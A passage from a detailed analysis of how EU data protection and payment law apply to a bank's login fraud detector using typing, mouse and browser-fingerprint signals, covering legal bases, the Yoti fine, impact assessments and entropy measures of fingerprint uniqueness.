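Payment law makes it harder for a bank to argue that typing profiles fall outside Article 9. EU rules on strong customer authentication require factors from two of three groups: something the customer knows, has or is. In a June 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted keystroke dynamics, and even the angle at which a customer holds a device, as something the customer "is". The method must be very unlikely to accept an unauthorised person. A bank that relies on this opinion therefore has to convince its payment supervisor that typing reliably distinguishes the customer from other people, so it can hardly tell the data protection authority that the same profile does not confirm a unique identity.

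A bank that uses typing patterns only to adjust a risk score has a somewhat better argument that Article 9 of the GDPR does not apply, especially if the comparison is crude. But it is still comparing the session with one particular person's profile, so it should plan as if Article 9 applies.

### The Yoti decision

The AEPD applied its stricter view to Yoti, a British company whose app stores proof of a person's identity, and fined it €950,000. The app makes a template of the user's face at registration and compares the user's face with that template at each later transaction. According to Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*, such a match counts as "uniquely identifying" even when the person has already uploaded an identity document. The fine covers three breaches of the GDPR, so it does not show how much the AEPD would fine a company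 for misclassifying biometric data alone.

The decision is not final. *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended* (Lauwereys and Brandstätter, 2026) reported in April that Yoti did not have to pay while its appeal was under review. *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (MLex, 2026) adds that the appeal is before Spain's National Court. Yoti announced that it would remove the app from Spanish app stores on 10 September because compliance would mean offering a non-biometric option that it considers less secure. Existing users could keep the app.

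Yoti's case concerned faces, and no court has yet ruled on whether the same reasoning extends to typing. A bank's typing recognition system works like Yoti's, since each stores a profile of one person and compares it with new data at every use. But Article 4(14) mentions facial images and not typing, and a bank could argue that typing is too variable to confirm anyone's identity. One point against the bank is that a script can record typing without the customer noticing, whereas Yoti's users know when they are showing their faces to a camera.

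The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, replied to the decision in June. Its *Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (2026) interprets the decision as meaning that a company may never make biometrics the only way to confirm that a digital identity belongs to its user. The AVPA objects that customers can lend a PIN to someone else and thieves can watch them enter it. Passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a device, can also be shared, because Apple and Google let groups of users do so, whereas a face cannot be passed on in this way. If an app has to accept a PIN instead of a face, a child can borrow an adult's phone and pass an age check.

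This objection is serious for age checks, but the AVPA also acknowledges that the framework for the EU's own digital identity wallet accepts a PIN instead of biometrics, even for confirming payments. The objection is weaker still for typing. A customer's typing rhythm changes with a new keyboard or an injured hand, so the bank needs a fallback anyway, and it can use the code it already sends to the customer's phone.

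### Data that could reveal an illness

Article 9 also covers data concerning health and data that reveal such things as ethnic origin or religious beliefs, whether or not the bank wants to identify anyone. A mouse path may show a tremor, and researchers have found signs of Parkinson's disease in typing rhythm. A device's font list that includes OpenDyslexic, a typeface designed for readers with dyslexia, suggests that someone using the device has the condition.

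The CJEU considered such indirect disclosure in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that allowed this deduction was processing of special-category data. Martínez Llamas and colleagues describe the case as one about requesting relatives' names on a form, but the ruling concerned publication. The difference is significant for a bank, which does not publish its logs.

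*OT* leaves open whether Article 9 applies if nobody ever draws the inference. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned data about visits to other companies' websites and apps, the CJEU held that the Article 9 prohibition does not depend on whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. It added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data about the customer, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

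In the Court's cases, the sensitive information was easy to infer from a partner's name, a visit to a particular kind of website, or a medicine. A log of mouse movements reveals a tremor only to someone who analyses it for that purpose, although on the strictest reading of these judgments any such log is health data, because some customers have a tremor. The EDPB's video guidelines do not treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as special-category data unless the operator uses it to deduce something sensitive. The guidelines predate *OT* and may now be too lenient, but without some such limit Article 9 would cover almost every detailed record of human behaviour.

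The most workable test is how readily the data reveal the condition in the form the bank holds them. Months of raw mouse paths stored under a customer's name are risky, as are motion-sensor readings taken many times a second. A number measuring how straight a path is would be much less risky, provided the bank deletes the coordinates immediately. The bank must not infer illness from any of the data it keeps. Martínez Llamas and colleagues would exclude such inferences from bot detection.

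The Digital Omnibus could reduce the risk for training data. The Council of the EU's May draft contains an exception for special-category data that remain incidentally in an AI system or its training data. The developer must take measures to avoid such data and erase any it finds. If erasure is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the developer must at least prevent the system from using the data to produce outputs. The exception would help a bank whose old mouse logs turn out to show a customer's tremor. It would not help with the keystroke comparison, because it does not cover special-category data needed for the purpose of the processing.

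Under current law, the mouse path can stay outside Article 9 of the GDPR if the bank uses it only to detect bots and keeps no coordinates. The keystroke comparison needs an exception under Article 9(2). Motion-sensor readings also need one if the bank uses them to recognise a customer's grip, and they may reveal health data even if it does not.

### Explicit consent with a real alternative

Article 9(2)(a) allows processing with the customer's explicit consent. The bank has to explain that it will build a biometric profile from the customer's typing, and the customer has to agree to that specifically, so a general cookie banner is not enough. The bank must get this consent before it starts building the profile. It cannot collect ten sessions first and ask afterwards.

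Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful under Article 7(4) if a company makes it a condition of the service. The AVPA calls this a "Catch 22" for identity apps, because their service relies on the biometric check for security. The bank can avoid the problem by letting customers who refuse consent use the code it would already require from those who refuse device recognition, provided it does not penalise them for refusing, for instance with lower payment limits.

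The AEPD published a guide on 3 December 2026 that sets out what it expects of an alternative to biometrics. The guide covers physical access to buildings, but the same GDPR rules on consent apply to a login page. El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026) reports that the authority considers a real alternative especially important for free consent, though it need not be identical to the biometric system. Having a card or code available does not by itself make biometrics unnecessary, but the organisation must check and document whether a less intrusive method would serve the purpose equally well. The bank would therefore need evidence that analysing typing catches fraud that a password and code miss, such as when a fraudster persuades the customer to read out the code.

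Consent can be invalid when people have little real choice. ANECA (2026), Spain's university accreditation agency, reports that the country's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined a private university €300,000 and €350,000 over biometric monitoring of remote official exams. The authority classed the data as special-category and found the students' consent invalid.

Consent is harder to rely on in fraud detection because the person typing may not be the person who agreed. The account holder's consent covers the stored profile, but it does not obviously cover the typing of an intruder, or of a husband who logs in for his wife. The bank has to measure that typing before it can tell that it belongs to someone else. It can reduce the problem by discarding measurements that do not match the profile, but then it cannot use them to recognise the same fraudster elsewhere. It also cannot rely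 on consent for a database of fraudsters, because fraudsters will not give it.

### Substantial public interest under national law

A bank that cannot rely on consent may consider Article 9(2)(g), which permits processing necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. Preventing fraud plausibly serves such an interest, but the bank can use the exception only if EU or national law provides a basis for it. That law must be proportionate and include specific safeguards. The available exceptions therefore differ from country to country.

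Article 29 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR is one of the most useful provisions for banks. It lifts Article 9's prohibition on processing biometric data where identification is necessary for authentication or security purposes. The Dutch legislator evidently assumed that Article 9 covers verification, since it included authentication in the exception. In 2019 an Amsterdam court applied the necessity condition to the shoe retailer Manfield, which required staff to scan a fingerprint to use the tills. It ruled against the company for not showing that less intrusive methods, such as passes or codes, were inadequate. A Dutch bank would likewise face the question of whether sending a code to the customer's phone is adequate.

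In Denmark, a private organisation that relies on substantial public interest needs permission from the data protection authority. The football club Brøndby obtained permission in 2019 to use facial recognition to keep banned fans out of its stadium. Like a search for known fraudsters, the club's system has to scan everyone to find a few people. A bank could cite the case as a precedent, but it would have to show that typing patterns identify fraudsters accurately enough to justify profiling all its customers.

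The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 permits processing if it is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, asking for consent would defeat that purpose, and there is a substantial public interest. This exception suits fraud detection better than consent does, but it is available only under UK law.

The current Payment Services Directive requires member states to permit the processing of personal data needed to prevent payment fraud, but that processing must comply with the GDPR, including Article 9's limits on special-category data. In 2023 the Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation that would expressly let payment providers process special-category data where necessary for their services and legal duties, subject to safeguards. A bank relying on that permission would still have to show that it needs typing profiles.

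### The Omnibus exception for verification

The Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 for verification. The Commission's proposal would let an organisation use biometric data to confirm a person's identity if the data, or the means needed for the check, are under that person's sole control. The Council's May draft keeps this idea and expressly distinguishes verification from identification. Both institutions appear to assume that Article 9 already covers verification, since otherwise no exception would be needed. However, a proposed amendment cannot settle what the existing text means.

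A fingerprint reader on a phone fits the condition of sole control. Under the May draft, people must be able to decide when and how an organisation uses their biometric data, and the organisation must have no technical means of reading the data in decrypted form, even at enrolment. The profile may stay on the user's device, and the organisation may store an encrypted copy if only the user holds the key. Where possible, the organisation should choose a method that involves no biometric data.

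The bank's planned keystroke comparison does not meet this condition. Its script sends every hold time and pause to the bank's server, which builds the profile and runs the comparison in the background. To meet the condition, the bank would have to move the whole process to the customer's device, perhaps into its mobile app, and receive only the result. It would also have to let the customer choose when the check runs. If no result arrived, the bank would have to ask for the code, as it would when a customer refuses consent.

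## Choosing a legal basis and assessing the impact

The bank needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR for each purpose, even when behavioural data fall outside Article 9. For data within Article 9, it also needs one of that article's exceptions. Four of the six legal bases are realistic for a detector: consent, a contract with the customer, a legal obligation and legitimate interest.

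### Why consent and contract cover so little

As with reading data from a device, consent suits recognising a customer's familiar laptop but not detecting bots, because a fraudster can refuse consent or withdraw it later under Article 7(3) GDPR. If a bank turned away everyone who refused, honest customers would not be consenting freely. A bank also cannot ask for consent and then switch to another legal basis when the customer refuses, because the customer would have had no real choice.

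A contract is a legal basis only for processing that is necessary to perform it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the main subject of the contract. Checking a password meets that test because a bank has to give the right person access to the account. Monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud probably does not, according to the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on online contracts. The contract must also be with the person whose data the bank processes, so this basis does not cover data about a thief, who has no contract with the bank.

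### What Recitals 47 and 49 settle

Legitimate interest is therefore the most likely basis for bot detection. Recital 47 recognises processing "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud" as a legitimate interest. Recital 49 does the same for network and information security, such as preventing unauthorised access and stopping denial-of-service attacks. Preventing credential stuffing falls under both recitals.

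The recitals help with only one of the conditions in Article 6(1)(f), and only for processing that is strictly necessary. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest (2026; final version dated 10 November) set out three conditions. The organisation must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not take precedence. It must assess and document all three before processing begins. The Board says legitimate interest is not a last resort, but warns against choosing it because it seems less demanding.

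In its response to the 2024 draft, Ecommerce Europe, a trade association for online sellers, asked the Board to delete the word "may" from the statement that fraud prevention may be a legitimate interest. It also asked the Board to cover any type of fraud and to accept future interests, because criminals keep changing their methods. The association is right that Recital 47 contains no "may" on this point. But deleting the word would change little, since a bank would still have to show that it needs each signal and that customers' rights do not outweigh its interest.

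### Applying the three conditions to the login page

An interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". The Board also distinguishes an interest from a purpose. According to Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, the interest is the benefit an organisation seeks, while the purpose is what it processes the data for. The bank's interest is preventing thieves from emptying accounts, and its purpose is to detect automated login attempts. "Combating fraud" would be too vague, because nobody could judge from it which signals the bank needs.

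The bank does not have to wait for an attack. In a 2019 case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the CJEU held that an interest must not be hypothetical, but that security need not already have been breached. This partly meets Ecommerce Europe's concern, because a bank can prepare for new account-takeover methods, though it cannot store signals for a kind of fraud it cannot describe.

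The requirement that the interest be lawful can also matter for security tools. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a Lithuanian case about shadow blocking, in which an operator restricts users without telling them. The court held that deliberately withholding this information was contrary to the principles of the GDPR. A bank that disabled transfers for customers it found suspicious, while letting them believe that transfers still worked, would risk the same objection.

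To be necessary, the processing must have no less restrictive alternative that could reasonably achieve the interest just as effectively. The comparison does not force a bank to accept a weaker defence, but usefulness alone is not enough. The CJEU has applied the test strictly in three recent cases:

- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), Meta cited network security as one reason for collecting data from outside its social network. The Court told the national court to check whether, and how far, security actually required those outside data.
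- In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the Dutch tennis federation had sold members' data to sponsors. The Court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the federation could have asked its members first.
- In *Mousse* (2025), a French railway company required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. The Court found that it could address them politely without knowing their gender. It added that a company cannot rely on an interest it did not disclose when it collected the data.

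The tennis case also shows why fraud prevention differs from most commercial uses of personal data. The federation could ask its members for consent and still reach those who agreed. A bank can't rely on consent to detect fraud, because the fraudsters would refuse.

Of the ten signals, the prototype property counts pass. The bank compares them with a table of known browsers, records only whether they match the stated version, and deletes the counts. A bot can easily fake its User-Agent string, so the string alone is not an equally effective alternative. The bank still has to confirm by experiment that the counts catch bots that its other checks miss.

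In the balancing test, the property counts do little harm because they reveal almost nothing about the person, and a customer whose browser does not match only has to enter a code. People also expect a bank to check for attacks when they log in. Wery reports that, under the final guidelines, the benefits of processing and the safeguards the GDPR already requires now count in the test. Ecommerce Europe had asked for both changes and gave the detection of fraud attempts as an example of a benefit. The bank may therefore count the protection of the customer's own savings in its favour.

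The complete font list is hard to justify for detecting bots, because the property counts and TLS handshake fingerprint can often reveal a false browser without it. The list can also single out a device and may suggest that its user has dyslexia. If the bank's tests show that the list adds nothing, the bank must drop it, however serious the fraud. If one font is useful, the bank can check for that font alone.

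Counting login attempts by IP address, comparing the User-Agent string with the TLS handshake fingerprint, and reading the webdriver flag should all pass the legitimate-interests test. Analysing the mouse path passes only if simpler checks miss too many bots. If the bank uses the canvas hash or font list to recognise a device, it already needs consent to read them, so consent is also the most suitable basis for the matching. The keystroke comparison needs explicit consent unless national law provides another exception. Using motion-sensor readings to detect bots fails the test if the desktop checks work equally well on phones.

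Customers can object under Article 21 to processing that relies on legitimate interest. The bank must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the customer's interests. Someone with a tremor might object to the mouse check, and the bank could turn it off for that account and always send a code instead. The bank would have much stronger grounds to keep counting failed logins, because every account needs that check.

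It is still unclear how much freedom the bank has in making this assessment. Wery argues that an authority should not replace a company's reasonable assessment with its own, but finds that the final guidelines don't settle how far the authority's review can go. The bank's best protection is a written record of the alternatives it tested and why it rejected them.

### What payment and security law adds

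Article 6(1)(c) provides a separate basis, legal obligation, which carries no right to object. Martínez Llamas and colleagues mention it alongside legitimate interest as a possible basis for bot detection. Legal obligation is difficult to rely on because security laws usually require a result and leave the choice of data to the company.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) address a similar problem in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to protect minors without listing the data they should use. The Board accepts that this duty can be a legal basis if the platform shows that the processing is necessary and proportionate, but tells platforms to avoid age checks that unambiguously identify their users. By the same reasoning, a general duty to prevent fraud could be a legal basis for some of a bank's processing, but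 the bank would have to justify each signal much as it would under legitimate interest.

Current payment law is more specific. The technical standards under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) require banks to monitor transactions for signs of fraud and to consider what is typical of the customer. At a minimum, a bank must take account of:

- lists of stolen credentials
- the amount of the payment
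- known fraud scenarios
- signs of malware during authentication
- unusual use of any device or software that the bank itself supplied

A bank that wants to skip strong authentication for a low-risk payment must also check for abnormal behaviour by the payer and unusual information about the payer's device or software. The device check requires some device data, but not a canvas hash or a font list. The behaviour check can use spending habits without typing data.

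The Payment Services Regulation and a new directive will replace these rules, according to PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026). Parliament and Council negotiators reached agreement in November 2025. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee backed the regulation on 5 May by 50 votes to 2. The regulation must then be formally adopted and published, and most of it applies only 21 months after it enters into force, as Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains. Banks therefore do not have to follow it before 2028.

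The article on transaction monitoring in the Commission's 2023 proposal covers both payments and online access to payment accounts, so it would apply to the login page. It permits banks to process four groups of data: information on the user, including "environmental and behavioural characteristics" typical of normal use; information on the account; information on the transaction; and session data, including the range of IP addresses used to access the account. Typing rhythm could arguably count as a behavioural characteristic. The list limits what a bank may use but does not require it to collect everything listed. The bank also may not keep the data after the customer leaves. Parliament and Council have negotiated the text since then, so the bank should design its monitoring around the wording published in the Official Journal.

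The regulation may still lead banks to collect more data. According to Mondaq, it requires real-time monitoring of instant credit transfers and ties refunds to monitoring failures. A bank that has to compensate victims has a financial reason to add every signal that might help. Having to pay compensation strengthens the bank's interest in preventing fraud, but a signal that catches no additional fraud is still unnecessary.

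Two cybersecurity laws impose broader duties. NIS2, a directive covering important sectors such as energy, transport and banking, requires appropriate and proportionate security measures. According to its preamble, these measures could involve personal data such as IP addresses. For banks, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) largely applies instead of NIS2. It requires them to detect anomalous activity promptly and devote enough resources to monitoring user activity. A bank could comply by counting failed logins and watching for sudden changes in traffic.

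None of these laws requires a bank to collect any of the ten signals in particular. The IP address comes closest to being required, because both the NIS2 preamble and the Commission's payment proposal mention it. The bank can rely on a legal obligation for the transaction monitoring that payment law clearly requires, and on legitimate interest for bot detection at login. The bank should be able to name a single legal basis for each signal if a customer asks.

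### Using the data for training, sharing and advertising

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle (Article 5(1)(b)), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what to consider when the purpose changes, including the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

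Retraining the bank's own detector on past logins is closely linked to the original purpose. The European Banking Federation told the Board that banks must be able to train and test fraud models on personal data, because otherwise nobody can guarantee their accuracy. This is a good argument for using real logins, since invented ones may not resemble the next attack, but a weaker one for keeping raw data. If the model receives only the straightness of a mouse path, the bank can train it on that number and the eventual outcome of the login, without the coordinates or the customer's name.

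The EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a basis for developing AI models in some cases. For models trained on scraped web pages, its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, recommend considering synthetic data first, setting precise collection criteria and filtering out unneeded data. The same measures would work for login data, although the bank collects these directly from its customers. The bank could train on synthetic logins where they perform as well as real ones and keep real logins for attacks it cannot simulate.

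Sharing data with other companies is harder to justify. Suppose a browser used to attack the bank later appears at an online shoe shop. Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties, so the shop's interest in being warned can count. However, most of the bank's customers will never visit the shop, and they do not expect it to learn anything from their logins. The bank could instead share the attacking server's address or the attack pattern, which is less intrusive than giving every merchant a database of customers' fingerprints. After *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the shop would also have to show that its security requires data from elsewhere.

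Neither DORA nor the Commission's payment proposal creates a general right for merchants to pool device fingerprints. DORA lets financial firms exchange information about cyber threats within trusted groups, provided they follow the GDPR. The proposal would let payment providers exchange the account identifier of a suspected fraudulent payee, but only with sufficient evidence and after a joint impact assessment.

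Using data from a security check for advertising is incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Customers accept the check because it protects their accounts, and using their device data to target loan offers would serve a different interest. As in the tennis case, the bank could ask for their consent first, and those who refuse would lose no protection. The bank should keep detector data out of its marketing systems unless a customer has separately agreed.

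### Dividing responsibility with a vendor

A detection vendor can have different roles for different uses of the same data. For AI training sets, the EDPB judges case by case which organisations are controllers, joint controllers or processors for each operation. If the vendor is only the bank's processor, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract covering matters such as confidentiality, subcontractors, deletion and audits.

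If the vendor also uses the login data to improve a product for all its clients, it needs its own legal basis as a controller. The bank still bears some responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a clothing website embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU held the website jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. It also required each company to have its own legitimate interest. A bank that embeds a vendor's script knowing that the vendor will reuse the data is in a similar position.

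The simplest solution is to forbid reuse in the contract and make it technically difficult, for example by sending the vendor computed features instead of raw signals. The bank should also ask how the vendor trained its model. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB expected organisations that deploy a model to make appropriate checks on whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully. Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance when it buys technology, so it cannot cite the vendor's secrecy as an excuse to its supervisor.

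### When an impact assessment is compulsory

A data protection impact assessment examines the risks of processing personal data before the processing begins. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It lists three such cases: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale processing of special-category or criminal-offence data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

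If the bank compares typing profiles for a large number of customers, it should assume that it is processing special-category data on a large scale and must carry out an impact assessment. The rest of the detector probably needs an assessment too. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines list nine warning signs, any two of which are usually enough to require one. The bank's detector shows three of them, because it scores people, processes data on a large scale and can stop a customer from using a service. The guidelines give a bank that screens customers against a fraud database as an example of scoring. National authorities also publish lists of processing that always requires an assessment.

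Martínez Llamas and colleagues argue that operators of bot detectors can avoid the need for an impact assessment through data protection by design and by default. They suggest limiting the data, choosing less intrusive responses, having a person oversee decisions, and using fingerprints only to tell bots from people. They are right when the design removes the reason for the assessment. For example, a small shop might read only the webdriver flag at checkout, show a puzzle if the flag is set, and store nothing. The shop does not score people on a large scale or lock them out, so it probably needs no assessment.

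The argument does not work for the bank. Martínez Llamas and colleagues link the duty to carry out an impact assessment to Article 22, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Article 35 is broader, because it covers decisions based on automated evaluation even if a person makes the final choice. Having an analyst review blocked logins may reduce the harm, but the detector still falls under Article 35. Short retention and limited data also reduce the risk, but the assessment is meant to examine those safeguards. Similarly, under the EDPB's DSA guidelines, an assessment is likely to be mandatory once a very large platform has identified systemic risks, even though the DSA also requires the platform to reduce them.

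Good design can make the bank's assessment shorter and its result more favourable. If an operator believes it needs no assessment despite several warning signs, the Working Party expects it to document its reasons and its data protection officer's views, which involves much of the same analysis as an assessment.

The bank can build its assessment from one short entry per feature. An entry for the property counts might look like this, with invented test results:

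| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Whether the property counts match the stated browser version (yes or no) |
| Purpose | Detect automated login attempts that use a false browser identity |
| Alternative tested | User-Agent string and TLS handshake fingerprint alone, on four weeks of logins; they missed 140 of 1,000 known bot attempts, and adding this feature reduced that to 60 |
| Risk | Customers with rare browsers or privacy extensions may fail the check and have to enter a code; stored counts could help to recognise a browser |
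| Safeguard | Delete the counts after comparison; never block a login because of this feature alone; do not share the result or use it for marketing |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a browser update doubles the number of mismatches |

The entry for the font list would stop at the alternative tested and note that the bank rejected the feature. Keeping rejected features in the record lets the bank show an authority that it did compare features with alternatives.

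The EDPB adopted a template for impact assessments in April 2026, and the Digital Omnibus would introduce common EU templates and lists. The EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* calls this proposal positive. Common lists would help a vendor whose clients now face different national lists. Whichever template the bank uses, it must consult its data protection authority under Article 36 before starting the processing if the assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

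## Measuring what each signal reveals about a person

For the risk entry in its impact assessment, the bank needs figures on how far each feature narrows down who is logging in and what else it reveals about that person. Researchers usually measure how identifying a device feature is by its entropy. For typing and movement, they train a model and count how often it recognises someone.

### Entropy and anonymity sets

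Entropy measures how finely a feature divides a group of users. If p is the share of users who have a particular value, the Shannon entropy of the feature is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all values. The unit is the bit, and each bit roughly halves the group of people who could have produced the value.

Suppose a bank has eight customers. Four use Chrome, two use Safari, one uses Firefox and one uses Edge. The entropy of "browser" is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. It would be zero if all eight used Chrome, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if each used a different browser. Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by this maximum, here 1.75 / 3 = 0.58.

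An anonymity set is the group of users who share a fingerprint. Here the four Chrome users form one set and the two Safari users another, while the Firefox and Edge users are each alone. The average set contains two people, but two of the eight customers are unique. Such people are often not visible in averages, including entropy. If most customers have the standard fonts for their system, the entropy of the font list is lower, but someone who has installed a rare typeface still stands out. The bank should therefore report the share of customers in very small sets alongside the entropy.

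### Why entropies do not add up

Features overlap, so the bank cannot add their entropies. The correct formula for two features is

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is what Y still reveals to someone who already knows X. Suppose two of the Chrome users have Windows and two have macOS, both Safari users have macOS, and the other two customers have Windows. The operating system splits the group evenly, so its own entropy is 1 bit. But it tells the bank something new only about the Chrome users, who are half the customers, so H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits. The two features together have 2.25 bits, not 2.75.

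The overlap between signals can be large. *FP-tracer* (Boussaha, Hock and colleagues, 2024) reports normalised entropies calculated from 85,576 fingerprints of desktop browsers. The User-Agent string scored 0.565 and the canvas 0.654, but the two together scored 0.743, far below their sum of 1.219. The canvas therefore adds only 0.178 for a website that already has the User-Agent string. Entropy also levelled off after about seven attributes, although some scripts collected as many as 27, so the number of attributes collected is a poor guide to risk.

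Calculating the joint entropy of many features directly requires a very large sample, because most combinations are rare. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates an upper limit by adding up the individual entropies and subtracting the overlap, called mutual information, between selected pairs of features. In the example above, this overlap is 0.5 bits. Language and keyboard layout overlap heavily in the paper's data, because many layouts are specific to one language.

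Conversely, a team that tests a long list of features on only a few hundred logins will underestimate what they reveal together. Among 500 customers, no combination of features can reveal more than log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, even if it would reveal more among a million.

### How many browsers are unique

In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, invited people to test their browsers on the website Panopticlick. Laperdrix and co-workers did the same in 2016 with the site AmIUnique. In a study published in 2018, Gómez-Boix and co-workers instead collected fingerprints from ordinary visitors to one of the 15 most popular French websites. Andriamilanto, Allard and Le Guelvouit collected many more attributes from the same French site for *Guess Who?* (2020).

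| Study | Fingerprints | Visitors | Attributes | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley, 2010 | 470,161 | People testing their browser | 8 | 83.6% |
| Laperdrix and co-workers, 2016 | 118,934 | People testing their browser | 17 | 89.4% |
| Gómez-Boix and co-workers, 2018 | 2,067,942 | General public, France | 17 | 33.6% |
| Andriamilanto and colleagues, 2020 | 4,145,408 | General public, France | 216 | 81% |

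The rates differ partly because the studies sampled different kinds of visitors. Laperdrix, Bielova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Browser Fingerprinting* that the earlier test sites attracted people who knew about online privacy. Such people may well have unusual browsers. The gap is widest for phones: 81% had a unique fingerprint in the 2016 sample, but only 18.5% did in the 2018 one.

Sample size matters too, because a browser that is unique among 100,000 may share its fingerprint with several others among two million. The two French studies suggest that collecting more attributes can outweigh this effect, since the later one found far more unique browsers at the same site. Browsers also changed between the studies. Plugin lists were the most revealing attribute in 2010, but browser makers have since dropped support for most plugins for security reasons.

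*An Improved Entropy Measure for Web Browser Fingerprinting Risk* (Berke, Bacis and Syed, 2026) shows that normalised entropy does not make samples of different sizes comparable, although it was meant to. A yes-or-no feature that splits users evenly always has an entropy of 1 bit, but its normalised entropy is 0.10 among 1,000 users and 0.05 among a million, even though it reveals just as much about each of them. Shannon entropy tends to have the opposite bias, rising with sample size because larger samples contain more rare values. Between the 2016 and 2018 studies, for example, the canvas's entropy rose from 8.28 to 8.55 bits while its normalised entropy fell from 0.49 to 0.41, so the canvas appears to have become more revealing by the first measure and less revealing by the second.

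Berke and colleagues propose a form of Tsallis entropy, 1 − Σ p², which is the probability that two users picked at random have different values. For the eight customers' browsers it is 0.66. A bank can estimate it well from a modest sample and explain it to a manager easily. But it barely distinguishes between very revealing features. A feature with 1,000 equally common values scores 0.999 and one with a million scores 0.999999, although the second is far more dangerous.

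A fingerprint also has to stay recognisable to be useful for tracking. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, 80% of fingerprints change within ten days, but Andriamilanto and colleagues found more than 90% of attributes unchanged after nearly six months. The two findings are compatible because a browser update changes the fingerprint as a whole but leaves most of its attributes unchanged. The bank can therefore recognise a device for much longer if it stores the attributes separately than if it stores one hash of the entire fingerprint, which will soon stop matching.

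### Recent measurements

Bacis and colleagues at Google avoided the problem of self-selected visitors by sampling millions of Chrome browsers in everyday use. They recorded only values that websites read, hashed them, and collected a small part of each user's fingerprint. Their bounds on joint entropy are accurate to within 1.5 bits with 90% confidence, so the estimated size of an anonymity set could still be off by a factor of almost three.

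Among 8,400 participants in the United States who agreed to share their browser attributes and demographic details, older people and people with lower incomes were more at risk from fingerprinting. Models could also infer age, sex, income and race from the attributes to some extent. A bank that measures only the average for all its customers would miss both effects.

*Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) used real browsing sessions to study where fingerprinting occurs, not how many users are unique. Thirty participants visited 3,000 popular websites over ten weeks in 2024. Fingerprinting occurred on 471 of the sites, but an automated crawl of the same pages missed 211 (45%) of them. On 15 of the missed sites, the scripts ran only on pages such as login and sign-up forms. Some sites identified the crawler as a bot and never started the fingerprinting script. The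 bank should therefore check what a vendor's script reads during real logins, because an automated scan of the login page may not trigger it.

The most recent uniqueness rates come from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In *Anti-Fingerprinting Telemetry*, Ritter (2024) announced that Mozilla would collect device characteristics from a random sample of users to guide its protections. Without any protection, over 60% of users would be unique, according to TechRadar's *Firefox's new anti-fingerprinting protections cut user tracking by 70%*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) put the share at roughly 35% before the latest changes and 20% after them. The 35% figure presumably reflects earlier protections. The new defences at first worked only in private browsing and in the browser's strict mode, according to Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections*.

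Firefox 151 extended the browser's default protections against fingerprinting in May 2026. They reduce the number of uniquely identifiable users by about 14% on average and 49% on macOS, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) gives the macOS reduction as more than 20%. The two figures would agree if the newsletter's figure is in percentage points, but Mozilla does not explain the difference. According to the newsletter, the canvas now gives uniform results for all Firefox users. A canvas hash should therefore reveal much less about a Firefox user than the older studies suggest, and will be less useful for recognising that user's laptop.

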